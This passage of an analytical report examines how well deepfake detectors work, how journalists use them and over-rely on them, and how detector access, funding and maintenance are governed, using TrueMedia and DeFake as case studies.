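Developers can calibrate a detector by running it on labelled files, recording how often files with each score were fake, and fitting a curve that converts scores into those frequencies. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested how well this works on unfamiliar generators, using three detectors trained on face swaps. The worse a detector was at telling a generator's fakes from real files, the less reliable its raw percentages were. The correlation between AUC, a measure of that ability, and calibration error was between −0.95 and −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

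With labelled examples from the new generator, Biswas could correct any of the detectors' percentages to within an average of 1 to 6 percentage points. The corrected scores weren't necessarily useful, since a calibrated detector that can't tell fakes from real files will give every file roughly the same score, equal to the overall proportion of fakes. Without new labels, a correction curve fitted to familiar fakes failed on the generators that the detector handled badly. An earlier version of the paper reported that calibration stayed poor even with the right labels, but Biswas traced that result to an error in how the calibration measure handled tied scores.

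### Why one file is not enough

A verifier usually has only one suspicious file. As Lin and colleagues point out, people use a detector because they don't know whether a file is fake. But calibrating a score or choosing a threshold requires many files already known to be real or fake. Lin and colleagues add that even a well-chosen threshold may stop working as new generators appear, and that it is unclear what balance of false alarms and missed fakes would suit a platform, a forensic laboratory and a newsroom alike.

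The default threshold of 0.5 is not a safe alternative. At that setting, several of von Stryk and Keuper's twelve detectors flagged none of the real phone photographs, while another flagged 98% of them. A threshold borrowed from an older test can also be misleading. With a threshold taken from older AI images, UnivFD raised few false alarms on phone photographs but caught almost none of the fakes in the 2026 dataset.

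A newsroom with an archive of settled cases can test a detector better than a single verifier can. AFP, for example, tested its models on pictures whose origins it had traced. The archive has to be fairly large, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 genuine files could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. The newsroom would also have to repeat the test as generators and phones changed.

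### Beating a tool that always answers "fake"

Vendors often advertise accuracy, the share of files a tool classifies correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of real and fake files in the test. The counts that fit Lin and colleagues' results are 200 fakes among their 232 political images and 141 among their 173 videos. A program that labeled every file fake would score 86% on the images and 82% on the videos.

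Most of the tools did worse than this baseline. Only four of the nine commercial tools beat it on images, and none of the three did on videos. On images and videos together, the baseline beat 14 of the 15 academic and government detectors, and none of the ten general-purpose AI models did better than it.

Ranking tools by accuracy sometimes put the worse one first. Among the general-purpose models, LLaVA-v1.5-13B had the highest accuracy on videos, although it called every video fake. GPT-5 had the best AUC on videos but an accuracy of only 69%. Among the commercial image tools, Incode correctly classified 91% of the images it accepted and Hive only 84%, but Incode's AUC was 0.527, close to guessing, and Hive's was 0.945.

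A program that always answers "fake" flags 100% of fakes and 100% of real files, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its answer is no evidence that a file is fake. Deshmukh and colleagues, whose test files were 79% fake, dealt with this problem by ranking models on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives such a program 0 and a perfect detector 1.

Accuracy on a test made up mostly of fakes can still be meaningful to some users. A desk that received the same mix of files, and minded missing a fake as much as rejecting a genuine picture, would make fewer mistakes by calling everything fake than by following most of these tools. But it would also reject every genuine picture, which few editors would accept.

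### How much does a second detector add?

Verifiers often run a file through several detectors. If the detectors' errors are independent, the verifier can multiply their ratios. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags 10% of real files has a ratio of 9, so two such detectors have a combined ratio of 81 when both flag a file. If a tenth of the files a desk receives are fake, one flag would raise the chance that a file is fake to 50%, and two would raise it to 90%.

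But suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms and 95% of its correct detections. Each detector on its own is as good as before, yet the combined ratio falls to 17 and the chance to 66%. If the second detector always gives the same answer as the first, it adds no information and the chance stays at 50%.

No one appears to have measured how closely real detectors' errors match, but there are good reasons to expect some overlap. Four of the twelve detectors that von Stryk and Keuper tested use features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Many groups have trained on the same public datasets, including Facebook's. Compression can also remove traces that several detectors rely on.

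*Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model weighs the results of several forensic tools instead of counting votes. On one face-swapped picture, two tools that mark suspicious regions both marked the whole face, a pattern typical of their false alarms. The model discarded both results and relied on two face-forgery detectors. The discarded results were correct, since the picture was fake, but the same tools would probably have reacted the same way to many genuine portraits.

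Negroni and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap by using five models that each look for one flaw in synthetic speech, such as unnatural pitch or overly smooth sound. They trained each model on real recordings and copies into which they had introduced only that flaw, so that it had nothing else to learn. The system then adds the logarithms of the five ratios, which is the same as multiplying the ratios. This still assumes independence, but a poor voice generator may well produce several flaws together. A verifier can at least see which flaw contributed most to the result.

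### "No manipulation found"

The likelihood ratio for a clean result is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), so a clean result is strong evidence that an item is real only if the detector catches nearly all fakes. LDM's ratio is 0.84, so a verifier who started with a 50% chance of a fake would still put it at 46%. Even with the detectors in the earlier table that caught about two thirds of fakes, the chance would stay above 25%.

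Clean results from several tools are weaker evidence than they seem. In Deshmukh and colleagues' image test, three of the tools that found no strong signal in the airliner video had caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes, with no false alarms. If they did equally well on videos and their misses were independent, three clean results would lower a 50% chance that the video is fake to 25%. If they tended to miss the same fakes, the chance might fall only to 39%.

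A missing watermark is weak evidence too, and even finding one is not always conclusive. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied using it. Their denials don't prove that AI wasn't used, but Google updated the tool after the investigation.

### Can a tool report its own uncertainty?

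Some researchers have tried to build detectors that signal when their answer is unreliable. One approach is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each of its internal settings instead of the single fixed value in an ordinary network. The Bayesian network analyses the same file many times, drawing different values from those ranges, and reports how much the answers vary. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, switches off random parts of an ordinary network on each run. If the runs disagree widely, the user should not trust their average.

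*Toward Reliable Models for Authenticating Multimedia Content* (2020) applied a Bayesian network to the older forensic task of finding traces left when someone resizes part of a picture. The network was good at recognising inputs unlike its training data, including pictures with unfamiliar JPEG compression. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) extended the idea to six deepfake detectors and nine generators. The detectors' uncertainty varied so consistently between generators that it could help identify which one had made a fake.

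Agreement between runs does not guarantee a correct answer. All the runs come from the same network and training data, so their errors tend to be highly correlated. If a new generator leaves none of the traces the network learned, every run may label the file real with high confidence. This is one reason to judge uncertainty estimates by their results. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gardoș, 2026) proposes doing so with observable criteria such as calibration.

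BBC R&D, the British broadcaster's research department, has also built a detector with Bayesian uncertainty estimates. Such a tool is useful to a newsroom only if journalists who see the uncertainty make better decisions. The vera.ai project planned to ask its users whether a way of displaying uncertainty helps them decide and whether they would rely on it, according to slides from the EBU (2023).

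Biswas found a promising warning sign that needs no labels. When a detector performed poorly on a generator, its scores across a batch of files tended to be closer to 50%. This measure identified the generators with badly calibrated scores almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. But it needs a batch of files from one source, so a verifier with a single recording can't use it, though a platform with thousands of such files might.

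A tool can also give no answer when its uncertainty is high. This would prevent some serious mistakes, but the tool would tend to skip the difficult files, where verifiers most need help. Skipping them can also inflate the tool's accuracy figure, which is measured only on the files it answers. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of files a tool answered alongside its accuracy on those files.

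## How do journalists use detectors?

The likelihood ratio shows how much a detector's result should change a journalist's mind. In practice, how much it does depends on the deadline, the story and what the journalist already suspects. Some of the most direct evidence comes from DeFake, the Rochester Institute of Technology's detector. Its developers asked journalists what they wanted while designing it, and later watched other journalists use it.

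### What journalists wanted

*DeFaking Deepfakes*, by Sohrawardi, Seng and colleagues, describes interviews with 11 journalists who did verification work, seven of them in North America, three in Europe and one in Oceania. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes and included a prototype for the journalist to try. The interviews took place early in the project, which the Knight Foundation, a journalism funder, began supporting in 2019.

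InVID was the only video verification tool these journalists used. When they suspected a deepfake, they looked for visible faults and for details that did not fit the context. One local journalist said the newsroom had neither the time nor the resources for a technical analysis.

The journalists cared more about accuracy than speed, and most would accept extra false alarms if the tool missed fewer fakes. AFP later made the opposite choice when it held back detectors that flagged too many real photographs. Both positions are reasonable. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes a journalist recheck a video, but one that reaches publication can discredit whoever filmed a real event, a danger that also came up in the interviews.

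The journalists also wanted leads to follow. One asked for tools that would let journalists keep doing their job, which was to "pick up the phone and call people". Others wanted to know which part of a video had been altered and how, where the video came from, and whether the accounts behind it were reputable. A detector that analyses only the file cannot help with the video's source.

The design met some of these wishes. DeFake would combine five analyses of single frames, changes between frames, the sound, the match between lips and speech, and the speaker's identity. A timeline would show where in the video each analysis had found something. But users would first see a verdict and a "fakeness" percentage for the whole video, because the researchers did not want to distract them with detail. They left out maps of the altered areas in each frame because these needed too much computing power.

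All 11 journalists wanted the public to have access to DeFake, because that would make their reports more transparent. But the project planned the tool for journalists only, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*.

### A role-playing game with an unreliable detector

*Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), by Sohrawardi, Hickerson and colleagues, put 24 US journalists into invented breaking-news stories to see what would happen when a detector was unreliable. The study used role-play because people are not always good at predicting how they will use a tool they have barely tried. The format came from Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game in which players describe what they do and a game master describes what happens next. Each story depended on a video that was hard to authenticate. The journalists chose how to check it, could run it through the DeFake detector, and decided whether and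 when to publish.

The journalists did most of their work as they would have without a detector. They began with ordinary methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to DeFake when they got stuck or ran short of time. They also checked more thoroughly when a video could have serious social or political effects. But according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), a few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. CJR adds that some also did so when their other checks were inconclusive.

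Automation bias and confirmation bias probably contributed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, and it may be strongest when a journalist has found nothing through calls and searches. Confirmation bias is people's tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits their existing beliefs. A journalist who thinks a video looks wrong, gets a "fake" result and stops checking may be showing both.

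The journalists also had trouble when DeFake contradicted their other checks. They often became less certain, and some began to doubt steps they had already taken or to suspect other characters in the story. Some loss of certainty is reasonable when evidence conflicts, but many detectors provide only weak evidence, which should not outweigh the account of a reliable witness who was in the room.

The researchers later also ran the game with journalists in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, they found that time pressure, the story's likely impact and explicit suspicions about a video affected how people used the tool, and they saw both biases again.

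A game with 24 players can show that over-reliance happens, but it is too small to estimate how often. The players also knew they were in a verification study, which may have made them more careful than usual. But a real newsroom has safeguards that a solo player lacks. At Full Fact, for example, a reviewer rebuilds the evidence before a fact-check is published, and would probably ask what supported the verdict besides the detector.

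*Dungeons & Deepfakes* argues for releasing detectors more cautiously and training the people who use them. Sohrawardi told the University of Mississippi that developers should describe the conditions in which their tool works best and worst, such as good lighting or heavy compression. He also said journalists could verify anything from context without a detector, though it would take longer. This is probably too optimistic for recordings like the one from Pikesville, which outside forensic experts had to settle.

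The team has since put more effort into training. It turned the game into a prototype for teaching verification and tried it in a small pilot. The University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026) reports that Hickerson and two colleagues from Rochester also wrote *Fake-Checking*, a guide for journalists.

### Can a trained eye beat the tools?

A journalist can rely too much on a detector only if their own judgement, or some other check, would have done better. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compares six free tools with the judgement of a professional investigator. Two investigators with law enforcement experience ran the tests.

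Three of the tools were forensic tools, which produce maps of possible editing that the user has to interpret. One was the InVID-WeVerify plugin, though the test covered its older image filters and not its keyframes or newer AI detectors. The investigators used these three tools on 100 images, 63 of them fake. The other three tools were AI classifiers, which label an image "real" or "fake" and give a score. These were tested on a different set of 150 images, 90 of them fake. Before that test, one investigator judged the same 150 images by eye, using only a zoom function and without knowing which were fake.

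The counts below follow from the percentages that Rettinger and colleagues report. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a flag.

| | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 52 of 63 (83%) | 11 of 37 (30%) | 2.8 |
| FotoForensics | 53 of 63 (84%) | 16 of 37 (43%) | 1.9 |
| InVID-WeVerify image filters | 55 of 63 (87%) | 23 of 37 (62%) | 1.4 |
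| FaceOnLive | 63 of 90 (70%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 8.4 |
| BitMind | 47 of 90 (52%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 6.3 |
| DecopyAI | 43 of 90 (48%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 7.2 |
| Investigator, by eye | 85 of 90 (94%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 14 |

The forensic tools caught most of the fakes but also flagged many real images, while the classifiers flagged few real images but missed many fakes. A flag from the plugin's filters was almost worthless as evidence, because the filters also led the investigators to suspect most of the real photographs. This is partly because some of the photographs counted as "real" had ordinary edits. A forensic tool that highlights such an edit is working correctly, but a journalist still has to find out whether the edit matters.

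Rettinger and colleagues conclude that people substantially outperform all six tools. The comparison with the classifiers is fair, although it rests on one person. The investigator never judged the forensic tools' 100 images by eye, so the comparison with those tools is not fair. The forensic tools' results also depend on human judgement, since somebody had to read their maps.

The classifier results show what might happen if a journalist relied on a detector. The investigator misjudged nine of the 150 images. Always deferring to FaceOnLive would have corrected six of those mistakes but added 29 new ones, on images the investigator had judged correctly.

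Journalists would do better to look again at an image when a detector disagrees with them. The investigator and FaceOnLive disagreed on 35 images, and rechecking those would have covered six of the investigator's nine mistakes. When the two agreed, they were right 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the investigator alone. The journalists in the role-playing game therefore had some reason to feel more confident when a detector agreed with them, but they became too confident, since agreement can't reveal an error that both have made.

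These results may not carry over well to newsrooms. The images came from research datasets, and some of the fakes came from older generators whose faults a trained person can often see. All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars, which suggests they would struggle with other recent products. The test used no video or audio, and no journalists took part. A journalist without forensic training would probably do worse by eye than the investigator, but could also search for the original image or call someone who was there.

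### Evidence that readers can check

Even a very accurate detector may not give a fact-checker much to publish. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024. All ten stressed that readers should be able to use the links and tools in a fact-check to repeat it themselves.

A Polish fact-checker said her organisation avoided paid tools for recognising AI content because its readers could not use them. Two others, in Nigeria and India, also said that free tools let readers repeat the check. The Nigerian journalist's organisation also could not afford the premium features of some fact-checking software. Newsrooms that avoid paid tools give up some of the better detectors, since commercial models have usually outperformed open-source ones in tests on real material.

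A free detector only partly solves the problem. Readers can upload the same picture to check the reported score, but a matching score doesn't show that the detector was right. They may also get a different score, because companies update their models. Rettinger and colleagues advise investigators to treat each result as valid only for the date they obtained it.

A detector's probability score can help a fact-checker decide what to believe and where to look next, but published evidence also has to persuade readers who don't trust the fact-checker. Readers can inspect a vanishing arm or a mismatched roofline themselves, but they can accept a score only if they trust both the newsroom and the company behind the detector.

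Several of the fact-checkers did not understand the detectors' scores. One asked Warren and colleagues what "65 versus 74 confidence" meant. Another said a bare figure such as 70% made him more sceptical, but he would welcome one with a reason, such as a source's history of retracted papers. By contrast, a high score made an Indian fact-checker more confident when he was about 50% sure that something was AI-generated. This is sensible if he knows how often the detector is wrong, but few tools publish error rates for the kind of material he checks.

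Schellmann and Kshirsagar found that journalists at a June 2026 workshop were more comfortable with a plain yes or no. A yes or no is easier to report than a score of 70%, but readers can't check it any more easily, and it leaves out the detector's uncertainty. It may also encourage the over-reliance seen in the role-playing game.

The fact-checkers wanted three kinds of explanation from automated tools in general:

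- What in the file or the sources led to the answer? The Polish fact-checker wanted a detector to point to the frames where a speaker's lips moved wrongly, which she could then show to readers.
- What did the tool check, and how? They wanted this in terms of their own work, such as which posts it had searched and with which keywords. One had followed a tool's link to an explanation and found a 20-page academic paper on deep learning.
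- Who built it, and with what data? Seven of the ten thought this essential for knowing when to rely on a tool. The Nigerian journalist had found that most AI tools could not understand his accent, and hoped developers would use more African data.

Only the first of these would normally give someone using a deepfake detector something to publish. The third would help them decide whether to run the detector at all.

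### Do explanations improve decisions?

Developers often try to meet the first need with a heat map, a coloured layer that shows which parts of a picture influenced the result. Forensic tools have offered something similar for years. Error level analysis, for example, resaves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes. An area pasted in from another picture may have a different compression history and so stand out.

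Sharp edges and strong colours can stand out too. In one of Rettinger and colleagues' examples, a genuine photograph with a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background was classified as fake after several of the plugin's filters highlighted the same area. The plugin's documentation warns that single filters can react to genuine pictures and advises users to look for agreement between them, but here the filters agreed because the same harmless feature had triggered them all. In another example, Forensically marked a building's repeating pattern as copied material.

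The maps can also make a fake look authentic. FotoForensics produced an almost blank map for an entirely AI-generated face, because no part of the image had a different history from the rest. A user who expected a fake to show bright areas would have taken the blank map as a sign that the image was real.

None of this shows whether a map makes decisions better or worse overall. For that, researchers would have to give people the same pictures with and without it. Warren and colleagues describe three experiments on explanations for AI systems that judge written claims and news:

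- Highlighting the important parts of a news story, or showing similar examples, did not change how true members of the public thought it was. But it made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.
- In a separate study, showing examples did not help people judge whether a claim was true.
- Written explanations helped members of the public recognise false information, but they did not help journalists.

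These experiments used text, so they are only indirect evidence about deepfakes. Visual explanations might work better, because people can look at the marked area and judge it for themselves. *Dungeons & Deepfakes* called for detectors that explain their results better, in the hope of fixing over-reliance. That may not work, since explanations increased over-reliance in the first text experiment.

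The most useful explanations probably point to something a journalist can confirm without trusting the detector. A journalist who sees that a speaker's lips don't match the words no longer needs the score. But a heat map over a face that looks normal shows only that the detector reacted to the face, and it can look just as convincing when the detector is wrong.

### Did journalists need detectors in the first place?

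Journalists may have rarely used detectors because they had little need for them. Fact-checkers interviewed in the winter of 2021–22, mostly in Germany, the UK and the US, had come across few political deepfakes and regarded them as a problem for the future. They struggled far more with genuine videos shared with false captions, which a deepfake detector can't expose. They also thought they could debunk a fake video of a politician by asking the politician or finding footage from another camera.

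The same argument still had support in 2025. For *Deepfakes and Fact-Checking* (2026), García-Marín, Noain-Sánchez and Salvat-Martinrey interviewed 11 members of Spanish fact-checking organisations and five academics between February and June of that year. One fact-checker said that spreading a video out of context was still more cost-effective than making one with AI. Tuquero, a journalist at the US fact-checking site PolitiFact, told the television station KGUN 9 that many AI fakes take little effort to debunk.

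But the argument has weakened as AI-made material has spread. The Spanish fact-checker put AI-generated hoaxes at 5–10% of fact-checks, citing EDMO, and said the share had been 1% or less a few years earlier. EDMO's count for December 2025 was 16%. At Full Fact the share is now nearly a quarter. False context may still be more common, but a desk that sees AI-made material every week has a much stronger reason to keep a detector at hand than it had in 2021.

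The average share also understates the need in some cases. WITNESS, the human rights group, ran a pilot service in which about 40 experts analysed suspicious clips. Shirin Anlen, who managed it, told GIJN that AI audio seemed to be the easiest kind of fake to make and the hardest to detect. Ordinary methods also help least with audio, as in the Pikesville case, and Deutsche Welle found the tools unreliable for it.

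Speed is not a very convincing explanation for why journalists rarely use detectors, since an online classifier takes seconds. Journalists spend longer deciding how much to trust the result and then finding evidence that readers can check. A detector saves time only if its result is strong enough to make some of that work unnecessary.

### What newsrooms use now

Journalists seem to use detectors more than they used to. None of the 11 journalists in the DeFake interviews mentioned using one, and only one of the 17 people who did or managed daily checks in the Nordic study named one in 2022. In 2024, half of the ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed ran suspicious material through several AI tools or otherwise compared results. The tools they named were Hive, TrueMedia and DeepFake-O-Meter. By late 2026, Lead Stories was running five tools on a single video. These groups are small and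 from different countries, so we can't use them to estimate how common detector use is, but the apparent increase fits the rise in AI-made material.

Newsrooms also have more products to choose from. CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) describes GetReal, a company founded by Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley. Emmanuelle Saliba, who had helped develop NBC's verification protocol, joined the company to help adapt its detector for newsrooms. Even she describes the detector as only one "layer of confirmation" among the checks journalists make.

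Most fact-checkers seem to agree with her about the role of detectors. The Spanish organisations use AI heavily to find claims, transcribe speech and track how false stories spread, but one fact-checker said that a conclusion could never rest only on an AI tool's answer. Another said that new tools appeared so quickly that no toolkit stayed useful for even six months. Bendahan Bitton, Ötting and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 journalists and experts for *Implications of deepfake technology for journalistic practice* and likewise stress the need to strengthen traditional fact-checking skills.

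Lead Stories went further in its check of the Riyadh skyscraper video, basing its verdict mainly on Hive's score and Google's watermark. The watermark makes that verdict easier to defend because it is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score.

Journalists increasingly use detectors, so lack of need is a poor explanation for why they rarely use the partnership tools. Most of the detectors they now name come from companies, though DeepFake-O-Meter is an exception. Schellmann and Kshirsagar argue that adoption of many detection tools lags because developers built them without journalists. That may be true of many tools, but DeFake's developers consulted journalists from the start and tested the tool with 24 more, and there is still no sign that newsrooms use it routinely.

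## Who gets access, who pays and who maintains the tool?

As DeFake shows, consulting journalists does not guarantee that newsrooms will adopt a detector. Somebody also has to decide who may use it, and to keep it running and pay for it once the research money ends.

Deciding who should have access to a detector is hard because opening it to verifiers may also open it to forgers. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) discussed this problem with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, research and human rights work, and concluded that there was no single best way to handle it.

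### How much does secrecy protect?

A forger with a copy of the trained detector can use it to train a generator until the detector no longer flags the generator's output. A forger who can only submit files to the detector can make many copies of one fake, each with slightly different noise, and submit them until one gets through. Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that this would take 1,000 copies on average against a detector that is 99.9% accurate.

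This estimate treats every copy as an independent attempt. If the detector catches a share *d* of the copies, the forger needs an average of 1/(1 − *d*) copies to get one past it. We can use the same assumption to calculate how much a limit of 20 submissions would help.

| Share of copies caught | Average number of copies needed | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 2% |
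| 90% | 10 | 88% |
| 65% | 3 | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one fake share most of their traces. A detector that catches the first will probably catch the second. But a forger who sees the scores can choose better alterations than random noise. Even so, a limit on submissions probably protects a nearly perfect detector much better than a mediocre one, so secrecy would matter more if detectors worked better. The better models in AFP's test caught about 65% of the AI-made pictures, and they missed the rest without anyone trying to fool them.

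Restricting access to a detector also works better against some forgers than others. Leibowicz and colleagues invented six characters to illustrate this. A propagandist and a school bully use consumer apps and are unlikely to study a detector. A state intelligence service can rebuild a detector from a published paper or steal a reporter's password. Restrictions have the most effect on people in between, such as a student who adds a published evasion method to a free video editor that the propagandist and the bully can then use.

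When a verifier publishes a detector's result, the forger learns that the fake was detected, even if the detector itself is secret. If the verifier also explains the flaw, the forger learns what to fix next time. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the explanation might make people trust the result less. Fact-checkers can hardly leave it out if they want readers to be able to repeat their checks.

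### Staged release

The Partnership on AI's steering committee proposed a compromise for the models in Facebook's contest. Researchers would publish papers about the winning methods but hold back the code and models for perhaps six months to a year, while trusted organisations could license them immediately. The Partnership on AI also suggested running detectors as an online service, with requests limited to the number a person might reasonably make. It thought that somebody would almost certainly gain unauthorised access to any tool in worldwide use, but that the limit would stop them from automatically training a generator to evade it.

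Leibowicz and colleagues added the idea of giving different groups detectors of different strengths. A few trusted groups would hold the best detectors and use them sparingly, on material that could affect millions of people. Civil society organisations would vet other users, give them weaker versions, and could pass the most serious cases to the groups with better tools. Leibowicz and colleagues also warn against sharing too little, because fewer researchers would then work on detection and most defenders would miss the latest advances.

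After a workshop with about 50 organisations, Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) set out six levels of access in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*.

| Who can do what | Example | Main risk from forgers |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can get the code, training data and software | Winning models from Facebook's contest | They can study its blind spots |
| Users run the software on their own computers | A downloadable app | They can test unlimited copies unseen |
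| Anyone can submit files to a service | DeepFake-o-Meter | They can test many copies unless the operator sets a limit |
| Approved users can submit files | AI image detector in AFP's plugin | They can break into an approved account |
| Verifiers ask experts to check a file | WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force | They can learn from published results |
| Only the developers can use it | Facebook's own detector | They can learn from which posts the platform acts on |

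### Who chooses the trusted users?

Unless a tool is fully open or fully closed, someone has to decide whom to trust with it. In early 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership on AI discussed this in focus groups of 12 to 15 people, including journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and Sub-Saharan Africa. WITNESS (2021) reports that many participants leaned towards controlled access through an intermediary, but also wanted open, non-commercial tools. They warned that a country's dominant media company might have ties to government or business, and that such a gatekeeper could shut out the community groups that most needed help.

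Leibowicz and colleagues also saw that restrictions could leave poorer countries with little access. They noted that some people might prefer this to useless detectors everywhere, but argued for trying to make access fair.

Open access also carries the risk that people without training or expert help will misread a tool's results. In March 2021, a video showed a detained politician in Myanmar, his face and voice distorted, describing how he gave gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. Many people suspected a deepfake, and some ran the video through an online detector, which gave a result of over 90% fake. WITNESS thinks the video probably wasn't a deepfake. The people who tested it did not know when such tools work and had no expert to ask. WITNESS concluded that open tools without support do more harm than good, so its case for openness depends on somebody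 paying for training and advice as well as software.

### TrueMedia's first year

TrueMedia, whose users' submissions became *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, has tried three of the six levels of access. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, founded the non-profit for the 2024 elections. According to Kim's *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, a single donor, Uber co-founder Garrett Camp, paid for its whole first year.

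Etzioni told Marketplace that TrueMedia typically ran each item through ten or more AI models. Some came from commercial vendors, and others were academic models that TrueMedia had adopted and extended. Human analysts also reviewed results.

TrueMedia's deepfake detector opened to approved media organisations in April 2024 and later to everyone, but lasted only about nine months. On 7 January 2025, TrueMedia announced in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) that users had until 13 January to download their data. By then the detector had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips, or over 200 a day.

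Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of maintaining the service was one reason for the decision. TrueMedia had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but concluded this did not fit its charter. Etzioni had also planned TrueMedia as a project for 2024, and said that the expected "tsunami of disinformation" had not arrived, although the problem remained unsolved.

A funder can reasonably pay for a detector for one election year, but verifiers still needed one after the election. A year later, Full Fact was finding suspected AI material far more often. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that AI-made items doubled to about 20% of the Indian fact-checking site's work in 2025. TrueMedia closed just before this increase, which would have made it most useful.

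On 27 January 2025, TrueMedia published its own detection models, the code for its website and a bot that checked posts on X (*Open source release*, 2025). The licence allowed commercial use, but the release could not replace the service. A newsroom would have needed engineers and servers to run the software, and the release presumably did not include the commercial vendors' models.

TrueMedia roughly followed the steering committee's timetable, giving trusted users access first and releasing the code almost ten months later. But the committee's plan did not cover what would happen if the service closed, and the team stopped maintaining the code just as it became public.

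### TrueMedia in late 2026

Later in 2025, Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy took over TrueMedia's technology. The school's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School* names Lisa Singh and Michelle De Mooy as the project's leaders. Sejin Paik, TrueMedia's former product manager, joined them to work with users. GeekWire reported that the service would be back online that year.

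TrueMedia has still not fully reopened. Its *How It Works* describes a closed beta (a limited test version) with a waiting list, and in November 2026 TrueMedia was still inviting visitors to request access. The new version accepts images and audio but not video. It also checks written claims, and forensic experts review the detectors' results. The project seems to be active, since it updated its privacy policy in June 2026, but a verifier with an urgent file has to request access before uploading it. In late 2024, anyone could upload a file.

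TrueMedia still thanks Camp's foundation for its support. Georgetown has given the project faculty, students and a more permanent home, but the project still relies on its original donor for at least some of its money. The page with the acknowledgement dates Georgetown's involvement to December 2025, "as the original nonprofit prepared to sunset", but the year is probably a mistake for 2024.

### What a working detector needs

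TrueMedia does not appear to have published its running costs, but staff probably cost more than computers. At $3 an hour, renting a suitable graphics processor all year would cost about $26,000. A service with ten models might need several, but GeekWire put TrueMedia's team at about 15 people, including volunteers and interns. Such a team has to retrain the models on new fakes, fix the website and answer users' questions.

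Researchers get little career reward for maintaining detectors. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that researchers advance by publishing, and that a paper normally has to describe a detector in full. This encourages researchers to reveal how their detectors work. It also encourages them to move on to new ones, since a researcher who spends a year keeping last year's detector accurate may have nothing new to publish.

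A poorly maintained tool can lose users permanently. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak of WITNESS report that some fact-checkers admitted they overlooked maintenance when judging a tool. If it did not seem useful, they dropped it and did not try it again, even after an update, unless somebody told them about the update. The researchers also want developers to plan a tool's retirement before releasing it, and to remove public access once maintenance stops.

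That advice is hard to reconcile with open-source release. TrueMedia could switch off its website, but it cannot recall the models it published, and people may still be using them years later on fakes the models were never trained to detect. A clear date on each model would at least help users judge the risk. DeepFake-o-Meter does something similar by letting users compare its detectors by age, accuracy and running time, according to the University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024).

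DeepFake-o-Meter, which the University at Buffalo and the US National Science Foundation have supported, was still running in 2026. The university describes the site partly as a place for researchers to test detectors on real material. This may help explain why the site has survived, since it serves its owners' research as well as the public. But the university warns that the detectors are research prototypes and may give inaccurate or inconsistent results, so newsrooms can't expect them to be as reliable as a maintained product.

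Some research datasets are licensed only for non-commercial research, so a commercial newsroom may be unsure whether it can use a detector trained on them. TrueMedia avoided part of this problem by allowing commercial use of its code, but that permission does not cover material in other people's datasets.

### Customers who can pay

One way to fund the upkeep of detectors is to sell them. Marketplace estimated in 2024 that about 40 start-ups were working on deepfake detection. Newsrooms are unlikely to be the best customers for these companies, because many have little money and need detectors only for some stories. A bank that checks customers' identities online is probably a better customer, because it faces a constant risk of fraud and can estimate that risk in money.

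Some developers already present their work to such buyers. *Probetruth*, from University of Michigan Innovation Partnerships, describes a detection company launched in 2025 as a cybersecurity business. Sumsub, whose researchers tested detectors on face swaps, sells online identity checks. TrueMedia's original project was about elections, but its page at Georgetown cites financial scams and identity fraud alongside political manipulation. These examples fit a move towards security and fraud, but they can't show how far the industry has moved overall.

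A move toward customers such as banks could affect what detectors do well. A bank mainly wants to know whether the face and voice on a call are real, while a verifier may need to check a blurred video of an explosion. But the money can also benefit newsrooms. Commercial detectors have usually done better than free ones on real-world material, and Lead Stories relies on several. Other customers may be paying for updates that fact-checkers could not afford to fund.

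Newsrooms risk having little influence over price or access. Researchers told anlen and Wojciak that free or cheap tools tended to become more expensive once they had many users. By then a fact-checking team may have built its routine around one of them. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* therefore asks governments and leading companies to subsidise access for journalists and human rights groups, and to fund long-term maintenance.

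### Sending the file to experts

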